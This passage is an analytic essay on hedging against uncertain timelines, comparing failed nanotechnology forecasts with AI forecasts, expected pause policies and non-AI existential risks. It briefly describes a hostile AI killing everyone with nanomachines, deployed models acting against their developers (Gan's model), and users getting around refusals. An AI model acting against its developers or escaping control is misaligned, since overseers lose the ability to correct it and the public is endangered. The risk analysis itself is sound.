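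Ben Snodin, who had a relevant doctorate and had spent the equivalent of nine months on the question, made more specific guesses in 2022. He thought advanced nanotechnology had a 20 to 70% chance of being physically possible. Assuming it was possible, his median date for its arrival was about 2110. He gave a 1 to 2% chance that it would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI coming first, and he called the number "very made up". His rough impression was that 35 years of research had made perhaps a tenth of the progress needed.

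| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, as Yudkowsky cites him | 1995 | 2015 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | No later than 2010 |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2005 | Within ten years |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2008 | Almost certainly by 2020 to 2025 |
| Snodin | 2022 | About 2110, if possible at all |

### Where the attention went

Yudkowsky turned to AI as the remedy for the dangers of nanotechnology, not because nanotechnology had disappointed him. In early 2001, he wrote in the thread *What's in store for 2008?* that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected. Over the next few years, he came to see AI as the main danger.

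The Foresight Institute devoted its 2010 conference to the combination of nanotechnology and general AI, and by 2017 it was running workshops on AI and blockchains. Snodin estimated that among people in effective altruism who focus on the long-term future, at most the equivalent of one half-time person had worked on nanotechnology strategy in the previous five years. Nanotechnology no longer had a separate entry in the risk estimates Ord published in 2020.

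The reasons are harder to establish. The Foresight Institute's history says that talk of grey goo put scientists off, because they did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible. When the US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative, it applied the word "nanotechnology" to almost any work at very small scales. Drexler argued in 2004 that fear of the dangers had helped push out his version. Open Philanthropy put more of the responsibility on the advocates, who had addressed the public before doing much technical work and had been dismissive of neighbouring sciences. Chemists then kept their distance.

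These accounts explain why few people did the research, but not why people who feared extinction stopped talking about nanotechnology. Bouchard (2023), in *Why won't nanotech kill us all?*, put that question to an effective altruism forum. The replies cited slow progress and the failed work on diamond. Both reasons are plausible, but people gave them more than a decade after the work stalled, and nobody produced a funder's or researcher's explanation from the time. AI may also have drawn away the same small group of people once it began to advance, but this is also conjecture.

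Some fears about nanotechnology now appear in arguments about AI. In one of Yudkowsky's recent scenarios, a hostile AI designs microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. Snodin also considered AI as a route to nanotechnology. He multiplied a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance that AI would then deliver it by 2040, which comes to about 3%. That was higher than his estimate for nanotechnology arriving without such AI. Raising the chance of transformative AI by 2040 to 60% and keeping his other two numbers gives 12%. On this reasoning, short AI timelines bring nanotechnology closer, but preparing for it becomes mostly a part of preparing for AI.

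### The argument about overconfidence

Garfinkel cited the episode as evidence that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence. He argued that the nanotechnology forecast closely resembled Yudkowsky's later one about AI, since both gave an unusually high probability of near-term doom from an emerging technology. He added that Yudkowsky had already thought about the subject a great deal, and that twenty is not so young that his habits of thought would have changed completely. Garfinkel's other clear example was the Singularity Institute's forecast that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

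Garfinkel himself called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a complete survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Critics thought this admission did not go far enough. One compared the 1999 essay to a stupid opinion from high school and said that a similar list could embarrass any leading figure in effective altruism. The critic also pointed out that the institute had called its date "only a guess", and that Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

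Another critic argued that people who start new subjects will always have mixed records, because they make large claims where others make none. The critic concluded that readers should rely on Yudkowsky more for which ideas to take seriously than for exact probabilities. Garfinkel mostly agreed that originality and calibration are separate. However, a planner deciding how much to spend on AI needs the probabilities.

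The reply about youth has some force, because people do learn and disowning a mistake is better than defending it. But few people found an organisation and spend years on a problem because of an opinion they held in high school. Yudkowsky has also excused the 1999 forecast by saying that hardly anyone then put probability distributions on such things, yet *The Plan to Singularity* contains one, with an eighteen-year range that was still too narrow.

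For a hedger, one man's calibration matters less than the fact that others made the same mistake. Drexler and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology were adults who worked on the subject full time, and their dates failed too. They read the same books and attended the same conferences, so their forecasts were not independent. A group like that can agree closely on a date without much evidence for it. The case also comes to mind because the forecast failed, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail.

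### What a hedge would have held in 2000

Yudkowsky's group was founded on a false deadline, but it was small and had few fixed assets, so it could turn from building superintelligence to warning about its dangers when its reasons changed. It ended up working early on a problem that many governments now take seriously. Even if this is read as a success, it is hard to credit the original plan, which was to build superintelligence as fast as possible.

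Suppose a funder in 2000 had accepted Yudkowsky's distribution. If the remaining 5% was split evenly between the two ends, nanotechnology had about a one in forty chance of arriving after 2020. A funder who divided the budget in proportion to these probabilities would have put almost nothing into the case that occurred. To hedge properly, the funder had to doubt the distribution itself, and had reason to, because most scientists thought the technology was impossible or very distant. Giving their view the same weight as the enthusiasts' would have raised the chance of a late arrival to about one half.

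Yudkowsky did plan for his timeline being wrong, but mainly for nanotechnology arriving early, before AI. For that case he proposed refuges in space and an AI design that could run on the first nanotechnological computers. He also suggested storing knowledge of AI where it would survive a nuclear war. He thought slower progress was equally possible but treated it as good luck, saying he would be "overjoyed" to have until 2020.

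A portfolio that allowed for both near and distant nanotechnology would have kept some money in work on pandemics and nuclear weapons, which would matter until nanotechnology arrived. It would have paid a few people to follow the laboratories and work on safety rules. It would also have funded research on making AI safe, which was useful in both cases, because rescue from near-term nanotechnology depended on a superintelligence that would not kill people, and Yudkowsky expected AI by 2020 even if nanotechnology was distant.

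The portfolio would not have included the race to build superintelligence. Suppose nanotechnology has a 70% chance of killing everyone if it arrives on schedule, while a hurried superintelligence has a 50% chance. Someone certain of the schedule should hurry. But if the schedule has only a 50% chance of being right, waiting carries a 35% risk from nanotechnology, against 50% from hurrying. (This ignores later dangers, which favor hurrying, and the chance to make AI safer during the wait, which favors waiting.) The risks people take to meet a mistaken deadline can do more harm than their neglect of other work. A hedge may therefore include refusing to do things that make sense only if the deadline is real.

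### How far AI resembles nanotechnology

With both nanotechnology and AI, people inferred that the technology would arrive soon because it was physically possible. They expected its ability to multiply or improve itself to leave little time to correct mistakes. They also took striking demonstrations as signs that the rest of the technology would soon follow. In 1989, IBM researchers arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name, and Yudkowsky cited this as evidence that nanotechnology was close. Snodin judges that the technique has improved little since.

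AI's record over the past decade has been very different. Snodin estimated that well-directed spending on advanced nanotechnology was $10 million to $100 million a year, which is less than Anthropic alone now takes in each day. Companies have little reason to pay for the first steps towards an atomic factory because those steps have few commercial uses. Each better AI model, however, can be sold at once, and the revenue helps to pay for the next. Nanotechnology's advocates extrapolated from designs that nobody had built, while AI forecasters can measure working systems every few months. Those systems have recently tended to beat the forecasts.

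AI also went through a long period of disappointment. J. Storrs Hall, a former president of the Foresight Institute, compared the two fields in *Foresight with peripheral vision*. He thought nanotechnology had lost its original aim of machines that build machines, much as AI researchers had earlier turned away from machines that learn. Both fields had produced useful gadgets but no revolution. AI researchers have since returned to learning machines, with visible results. A technology can therefore arrive decades after its first deadlines, and a planner who wrote off AI in 1990 would have made a serious mistake.

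The resemblance between nanotechnology and AI forecasts is closer when the forecasts go beyond today's AI systems. A forecast that AI will soon double the pace of technological progress depends on factories, experiments and institutions as well as on software. Moriarty's group lost ten months because its microscope tip needed slow repairs after each contact with diamond, a problem the theorists' calculations had not covered. AI could help solve such problems faster, but some will still take time in a laboratory.

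## How much probability to leave for late or no transformative AI

A funder who believed Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast in 2000 would have reserved almost nothing for the possibility that the technology would not arrive on his schedule, which is what happened. Anyone deciding how much to hedge against late AI has a similar problem, because many of the most detailed AI forecasts come from people who expect it early. Ord treats the disagreement between forecasters as a measure of how uncertain everyone should be.

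### Ord's argument for a wide range

In *Broad Timelines*, his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord argues that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Informed people still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and they bring evidence and rules of thumb from many fields, which no one person is well placed to judge. A forecaster who keeps a narrow range has to assume that hardly any of these equally capable people see the matter more clearly, even though the other side is right about half the time in a disagreement between equals.

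Ord also points out that the forecasters hold wide ranges themselves. His example of long timelines was Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. The figures he gave in March were for different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast as of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
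| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Likeliest year 2028; median 2030; 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

An 80% range leaves a 10% chance beyond each end, so Ord left 10% for dates after about 2126, and Kokotajlo left at least 10% for dates after 2050.

In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Ord noticed that their three probability distributions had the same lopsided shape, stretched to different lengths, and overlapped considerably despite very different medians. By March 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later and Erdil's had moved earlier. Ord thought a simple mixture of the three would be reasonable to believe.

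Ord also suspects that part of the disagreement is only apparent. People worried about AI say that it could transform the world within a few years, while more conservative people say that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true under Ord's distribution. If he is right, his argument from expert disagreement is weaker, but the argument from the wide range of dates that individual experts give still holds.

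### How the forecasts moved in November 2026

The March figures are now out of date, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent three months inside Anthropic. They estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, their plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and they saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

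*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling of progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double total progress. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, discovery speeds up only with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, which brought Cotra's rough guess to ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally reported twelve. If the gains compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

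Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts five days after METR published figures implying that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% even under the group's most aggressive model. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In January, the group had placed superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

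The year's results in mathematics also shortened some people's timelines. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. AI's rapid progress in fields where answers can be checked, especially mathematics, persuaded Patel that AI research would also advance rapidly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of these changes but worried that some people had come to expect superintelligence in 2027.

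Several of the other new forecasts come from two episodes of Patel's podcast. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the views of Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. Patel (2026) hosted Kokotajlo and Erdil together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, with no deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
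| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, with no slowdown | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
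| Erdil | The same explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The event in the top row is almost the same as the one Kokotajlo forecast in March, when he gave it a 27% chance of happening by 2028. For hedging, the table has a gap because nearly every row concerns the next four years. Only Erdil's median bears directly on 2040. It is five years earlier than the median Ord reported, though the wording of the event has changed, and it still leaves half of the probability after 2040.

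Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings on the automation of AI research and then had second thoughts. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, and METR has no evidence about that step.

Tadepalli also doubts the size of the effect. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the latest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli estimates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. These are good reasons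 to doubt the tenfold figure, but weaker reasons to doubt that progress has sped up, which METR measured more directly.

### Mixing the forecasts

Suppose three forecasters put the probability of no transformative AI by the end of 2040 at 15%, 40% and 60%. These numbers are invented but plausible. In March, Kokotajlo left 24% for dates after January 2037, and Ord left a little under half for dates after 2040. A funder who trusts all three forecasters equally takes the average, which is about 38%.

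The funder should average the probabilities rather than the dates, because averaging three median dates gives a single year and leaves out the probability of a late arrival.

| Weight on the 15% forecaster | Weight on the 40% forecaster | Weight on the 60% forecaster | Chance of no transformative AI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | 38% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 29% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 22% |
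| 20% | 20% | 60% | 47% |

Even complete trust in the earliest forecaster leaves 15%, because that forecaster has a late tail too.

The obvious objection to equal weights is that people who expected rapid progress have recently forecast better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that even the leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic over the previous eighteen months. A forecaster who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

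This is a sound reason to give the early forecasters more weight, but not all of it. They were right mostly about near-term abilities and revenue, while the dispute about 2040 is over whether such abilities will carry over to the rest of the economy. Todd's rule also allows for events to take up to three times as long as forecast. If the rule held over longer periods, which nobody has tested, a forecast of three years would mean three to nine years.

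The early forecasts are not independent, either. Most of the November revisions cite the same METR report, whose best evidence outsiders can't see. Cotra works at METR, though not on that project, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's post before it appeared. A funder who treats each forecast as independent will count the same evidence several times. Something like the 60% row seems easier to defend than either equal weights or near-total trust in the early forecasts.

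### What a year without arrival should change

Suppose the three forecasters also give 30%, 10% and 3% to transformative AI arriving during 2027, and the year passes without it. Weighting them equally, the funder had given this outcome a probability of about 86%. The whole 38% for late arrival lies within that 86%, so it rises to 38 divided by 86, or about 45%. The funder should also trust the early forecaster less, and the same calculation lowers that forecaster's weight from 33% to 27%.

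If the three had given 60%, 25% and 10% to transformative AI arriving by the end of 2029, three years without it would raise the chance of none by 2040 to 56%. Some of that increase is less useful than it looks, because 2040 would then be only eleven years away, and a programme that needs fifteen years would depend on the chance of none by 2044.

A year's news can easily change a forecast more than the year passing without transformative AI. Transformative AI did not arrive in 2026, so by the calendar rule alone every forecaster should have moved their timeline slightly later. Most of the forecasters above moved theirs earlier, because the evidence of faster research mattered more. For 2027, the better test is whether AI takes over AI research, as Lifland and colleagues expect. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to that had happened by the end of 2028.

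A delay may also leave forecasters less certain. The AI Futures Project expected another year of evidence to narrow its forecast range if AI stayed on schedule or sped up. If AI fell behind, the range might widen, because computing power and research staff will grow more slowly in later years and each missing advance could take longer to arrive.

### What could fill the late tail

Erdil's main doubt concerns computing power. In Patel's discussion, Erdil describes a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers keep finding more efficient methods on a fixed stock of chips and data, until ten years of progress fit into perhaps six months. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. If it doesn't happen, progress depends again on new chip factories and power stations, which take years to build. In grading its own scenario, the AI Futures Project noted that it also expects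 growth in training compute to slow.

AI may also lack abilities that are hard to train. A model can attempt a mathematical problem thousands of times and check each answer, but nobody can run thousands of companies to teach a model management. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it closely. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that today's models are missing basic learning abilities and that this limits what they can do at work. Patel nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks automated AI research will come first. Kokotajlo similarly expects such weaknesses to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. So the missing abilities would make transformative AI late only if they also hold back AI research, or if automated researchers can't overcome them without data from the outside world.

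The world may also be slow to use what AI can do. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the claim that superintelligence is imminent from the claim that it will transform society soon afterwards. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people lived. Slow adoption would delay the event Ord forecasts, which includes a doubling of technological progress, but not the one Kokotajlo forecasts, which is about AI's abilities. Until adoption caught up, an AI could be dangerous while laboratories and hospitals still worked much as they do now. AI safety would then be urgent, and ordinary work on pandemics would keep most of its value.

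Governments or companies could also stop or slow development. The newest forecasts deliberately exclude this possibility. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano's one in three rests on a similar condition, so a funder has to add the possibility back in. If a forecaster gives 85% to transformative AI by 2040 without intervention, a 20% chance of a ban that holds until then lowers the chance of arrival by 2040 to 68% (80% of 85%). The chance of later or no arrival more than doubles, from 15% to 32%, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed. A short pause would add much less.

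### Whether "never" needs its own share

Snodin's nanotechnology forecast first estimated the chance that the technology was possible at all, then gave a date. Separating whether from when is also worthwhile for AI, though for different reasons. Human brains show that physics permits general intelligence, so if transformative AI never arrives, the cause is more likely to be a permanent ban, a catastrophe that ends research, or the world adopting very capable AI without being transformed by it. Each is possible, but none looks likely enough to deserve a large share of the probability, and all of them fit within the final 10% that Ord gives to dates more than a century away.

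A small probability that transformative AI never arrives grows as years pass without it. Suppose a forecaster assigns 5% to "never" and 75% to arrival before 2050. If it hasn't arrived by 2050, the probability of "never" rises to 20%, because only 25% of the original probability remains and "never" accounts for 5 points of it.

Whether to separate "never" from "late" depends on the decision. A vaccine programme that needs fifteen years does equally well whether transformative AI comes in 2090 or never, so its funder can put both under "late". AI safety research might still help in 2090, but most of it would be wasted if transformative AI never came. A funder choosing between the vaccine programme and safety research should keep a few percentage points for "never", but not expect the exact number to affect the comparison much.

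### Convenient dates

Ord worries that people will respond to a wide distribution over AI timelines by choosing whichever date suits them from the range that experts allow, and he expects many government ministers to do this. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt.

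Hedgers can make the same mistake, since the director of a pandemic charity has an obvious reason to prefer late dates. A 29% chance of no transformative AI by 2040 still leaves a 71% chance that it arrives by then. A researcher who has staked a career on 2027 has the opposite temptation. Mowshowitz rejects plans that assume more time than that, as well as plans that fail without a fallback if the crucial events come later. Waiting for the experts to agree won't help. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved until the events are happening, when only crude responses will be left.

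## The other risks in a world where AI is paused, banned or stalls

If transformative AI comes late, people will spend more years exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the AI systems that already exist, but researchers will also have more time to make advanced AI safe. Whether a delay lowers the total risk depends on which effect is larger, which depends partly on why AI is late.

### Risks that accumulate and risks met once

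The chance of nuclear war in any given year may be small, but it adds up for as long as countries keep the weapons. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this a state risk, because it comes from remaining in a vulnerable state. The arrival of superintelligence is mostly a step risk, which people face once, when they build it. If they survive and the superintelligence is aligned, it may end many of the state risks.

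Engineered pandemics have features of both. Discovering how to make an extremely dangerous pathogen is a step, but once the method exists, somebody could use it in any year, so a planner should mostly treat the risk as one that accumulates.

Suppose the risks other than AI have a combined hazard rate of *h*, meaning the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. A delay of *T* years therefore adds a risk of

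1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

A hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to a 1.98% risk over a twenty-year delay. Suppose safety research during those twenty years would cut the risk from AI from 10% to 7%. Humanity would then have a 98.0% chance of surviving the wait and a 93% chance of surviving the arrival of AI, or 91.2% overall. That is little more than one percentage point better than the 90% chance without the delay.

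| Yearly hazard from other risks | Risk added by a 20-year delay | Total risk with the delay (10% without it) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.0% | 7.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.16% | 3.2% | about 10% |
| 0.3% | 5.8% | 12.4% |

The gain and loss from the delay cancel if the risk from everything except AI is about 0.16% a year. Ord's estimates for those risks come to roughly 0.07% a year if spread evenly over the century, less than half that level. But tripling them, which is within Ord's own margin of error, would make the delay harmful.

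The timing of the safety gains also matters. If researchers made all three points of progress in the first five years, launching then would leave a total risk of 7.5%, and waiting the other fifteen years would only add danger. Binder's 2021 model, as Bostrom summarizes it, gives the general rule that people should wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the level of the background hazard.

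### An early comparison

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, the alignment problem would take fifty years to solve.

McAleese used Ord's estimates for the risk that delay adds. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters such as asteroids together add only about 0.003% a year, some 300 times less than a year of alignment research removes. If these were the only other dangers, a thousand-year delay would add about three percentage points of risk.

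McAleese counted engineered pandemics and other dangerous new technologies separately, as step risks. Together they came to about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. These risks are the best argument for hurrying to build superintelligence. If people survive its arrival, an aligned AI can help them survive the later technologies, which they would otherwise have to face without its help. But hurrying also leaves less time for alignment research.

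McAleese concluded that delay lowers total risk when AI risk is high relative to the other risks, and raises it when AI risk is relatively low. One extra year would probably help, but hundreds of years probably would not, because alignment research would run into diminishing returns while other technologies became more dangerous.

The conclusion rests almost entirely on the guess that a year of alignment research removes one percentage point of risk. Spread evenly, 8% a century is about 0.08% a year, so the reduction from research is about twelve times as large. If a year of research removed only a tenth of a point, the two would be nearly equal. McAleese called the estimates very uncertain and thought it was enough to get them right within a factor of ten, but an error that large could change the conclusion here.

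McAleese also recommended work on the other existential risks under almost any assumptions, partly because it would let humanity delay AI more safely. Someone who cares only about AI risk and hopes for a long pause therefore has a reason to fund pandemic prevention.

### Later models

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes a danger that McAleese left out. AI models already in use can act against their developers' intentions, and they have more chances to do so the longer they run. A pause prevents the step to a more capable model but leaves this state risk in place. If companies do no safety research during the pause, people are exposed to the risk for months without becoming any better protected.

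Gan's scenario starts from an AI Futures Project example in which rapid development has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control. The most capable model starts about 57 times as dangerous as a limit of roughly 1% a month allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If a company puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole process takes about 17 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can both stay within the limit and keep the delay to a year. Nobody has measured that productivity, so McAleese's most important number is still a guess four years later.

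Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. They have about forty years left on average, so their risk of ordinary death is about 2.5% a year. By the formula above, 40% of them would die during a twenty-year delay, before superintelligence could cure them. Bostrom supposes that success would extend life expectancy to about 1,400 years. On those assumptions, someone forced to choose between launching now and never launching should accept up to a 97% chance of annihilation.

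When waiting makes AI safer, the optimal pause in Bostrom's models usually lasts months or a few years. The best time to pause is after the first highly capable systems exist, because researchers can then test those systems. But he deliberately leaves future generations out of these calculations. Anyone who counts them should use the risk of extinction, which is much smaller than an individual's risk of death, and can therefore accept a much longer wait.

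Other hazards limit how long it makes sense to delay AI. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* recalls Bostrom's older argument that a delay of more than ten million years could be justified if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point. A delay that long could lower total existential risk only if the risk from other hazards were almost zero. If those hazards posed a 0.1% risk each year, humanity would have only an even chance of lasting 700 years.

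### Biological risk during a stall

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) responds to an argument often made for hurrying, that superintelligence would protect humanity from engineered pandemics. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find ways around the refusals, and at least one company will probably do a worse job than the others. Nobody yet knows how to make a pathogen that kills everyone, and the essay's main argument is that AI would bring that knowledge closer by speeding up biology in general, even if every refusal worked. If AI produces a century of progress in ten years, governments also have much less time to respond. AI could remove the danger entirely only once it was powerful enough to control what every laboratory does, which would be alarming in itself.

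Several readers disagreed. One pointed to computer security, where developers can use a new AI model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get access to it. Another accepted this for software but saw no sign that defenders have the same advantage in biology, where they would have to protect every living thing. The same reader suspected that for decades states had been able to build a world-ending pathogen for perhaps $100 million, but that none had wanted to. If so, the main danger from AI is that it gives terrorists this ability. A third reader thought that developers could steer AI towards defensive work, such as monitoring for early signs of an attack.

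The steering argument seems the best of these, but it depends on someone funding the work. If AI stopped improving today, people would still use the current models, and nobody could recall the ones that developers have released for anyone to download. Biologists would keep learning with the models' help, though more slowly than with better models, and the most powerful defences would never be developed.

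Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly hazard from engineered pandemics would be 0.05% without AI and is 0.15% with today's AI. A twenty-year stall would then carry a total risk of 3.0% instead of 1.0%, enough to cancel a three-point gain in AI safety. If continued progress instead raised the hazard to 0.5% a year for five years and then eliminated it, the total would be 2.5%, not much better than the stall. The claim that AI makes biological risk worse first is therefore a good reason not to rush, but it doesn't show that stopping now would be safer.

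### Five ways for AI to be late

The table gives a rough judgment of the largest danger in each case.

| Cause of the delay | What continues in the meantime | Likely largest danger |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty between the leading countries | Use of existing AI; progress in biology | Engineered pandemics, or a race if the treaty fails |
| Ban in one country | AI development elsewhere | AI, and conflict over who controls it |
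| Investment crash | Use of existing AI, with less money for research of all kinds | Engineered pandemics and international conflict |
| Technical plateau | Wider and cheaper use of existing AI | Engineered pandemics |
| War or pandemic that destroys chip supply | The catastrophe and its after-effects | Nuclear escalation or further outbreaks |

AI risk would remain even if a treaty held for decades. Bostrom warns that some countries might cheat, that enforcement could become oppressive, and that AI could advance explosively after the ban ended if chips and algorithms had kept improving. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, concedes that an overlong pause could expose people to other existential risks that AI would have helped them avoid. It wants any agreement to state the conditions for ending the pause.

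A ban in one country is unlikely to delay AI elsewhere. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country that leads by six months and stops alone. Its rival overtakes it after about twelve months, a result that largely reflects the catch-up time the model assumes. A funder should treat such a ban as changing who builds transformative AI, with little effect on when it is built.

An investment crash would be different because it would also reduce the money available for the hedge. A donor whose fortune is in AI shares would become poorer in the world where other risks mattered more. Such a donor should pay for part of the hedge in advance or hold some money in other assets. The crash could also prolong the danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. Faster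 growth can raise the risk in each year and still lower the total, because people reach the safer period sooner. Slower growth would delay that period and could raise the total risk, even if it lowered the risk in each year.

A technical plateau would not depend on inspectors or an agreement. AI takeover would be less pressing during the plateau, although one discovery could end it at any time. Pandemic prevention would gain the most importance, because today's models would become cheaper and spread to more people without getting much better at defence.

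### When a catastrophe causes the delay

Most of the world's advanced chips come from a few factories. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites a figure of 92% for Taiwan's share of the most advanced chipmaking in 2019. The chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that runs those factories, has said an invasion would leave them "not operable" because they need constant contact with suppliers and engineers abroad. New factories take three to five years to build.

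The paper's estimate of a 0.4% chance of transformative AI by 2043 now looks far too low, but its treatment of disruptions is still useful. It gives a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AI past 2043, so the chance of a delay from war is 30%. It puts the chance of a similar delay at 10% for pandemics and 5% for an economic depression. This leaves a 60% chance that none of the three causes such a delay. These figures assume that AI would otherwise arrive close to 2043, and the paper advises anyone who expects it within five or ten years to reduce the risks of disruption substantially.

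Even with much lower numbers, late AI and other catastrophes tend to occur together. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe war or pandemic in the next fifteen years, and AI is late in 75% of cases if one happens and 25% if none does. The overall chance of late AI is then 30%, of which 7.5 points come from worlds with a catastrophe and 22.5 from worlds without one.

A funder who treated late AI and the catastrophe as independent would multiply their probabilities, 30% and 10%, and expect both to happen 3% of the time. The true figure is 7.5%, because the catastrophe happens in a quarter of the worlds where AI is late, compared with about one in 28 of those where it is early. A grant that pays off only if both happen, such as one for rebuilding food supplies or making vaccines after a collapse, is worth two and a half times as much as the funder thought.

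Preventing the catastrophe is harder to value. If diplomats avert a war over Taiwan, AI probably returns to its earlier schedule, and people still have to survive its arrival. At a 10% estimate of AI risk, averting a war that would have ended civilisation keeps about 90% of the value it would have without that risk, and at a 90% estimate it keeps about 10%.

Planning for late AI favors slow projects that mature in the 2040s, but a war that delayed AI would have to come before AI did, perhaps within two or three years, so some of the hedge has to work quickly. If a forecast assumes these disruptions won't happen, a funder has to add them, as with a deliberate slowdown.

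### How likely a long halt looks

Support for slowing AI grew quickly during 2026. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on missile treaties (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). In July, Axios reported that a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). By September, legislators in the United States and Britain were seeking to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would make an American ban permanent and create a government department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

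World leaders at the United Nations called for restraint the same week. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risks, but said that the situation required practical solutions.

Companies have adopted only short delays. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day, but the US and Chinese governments did not join them (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). At the end of November, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

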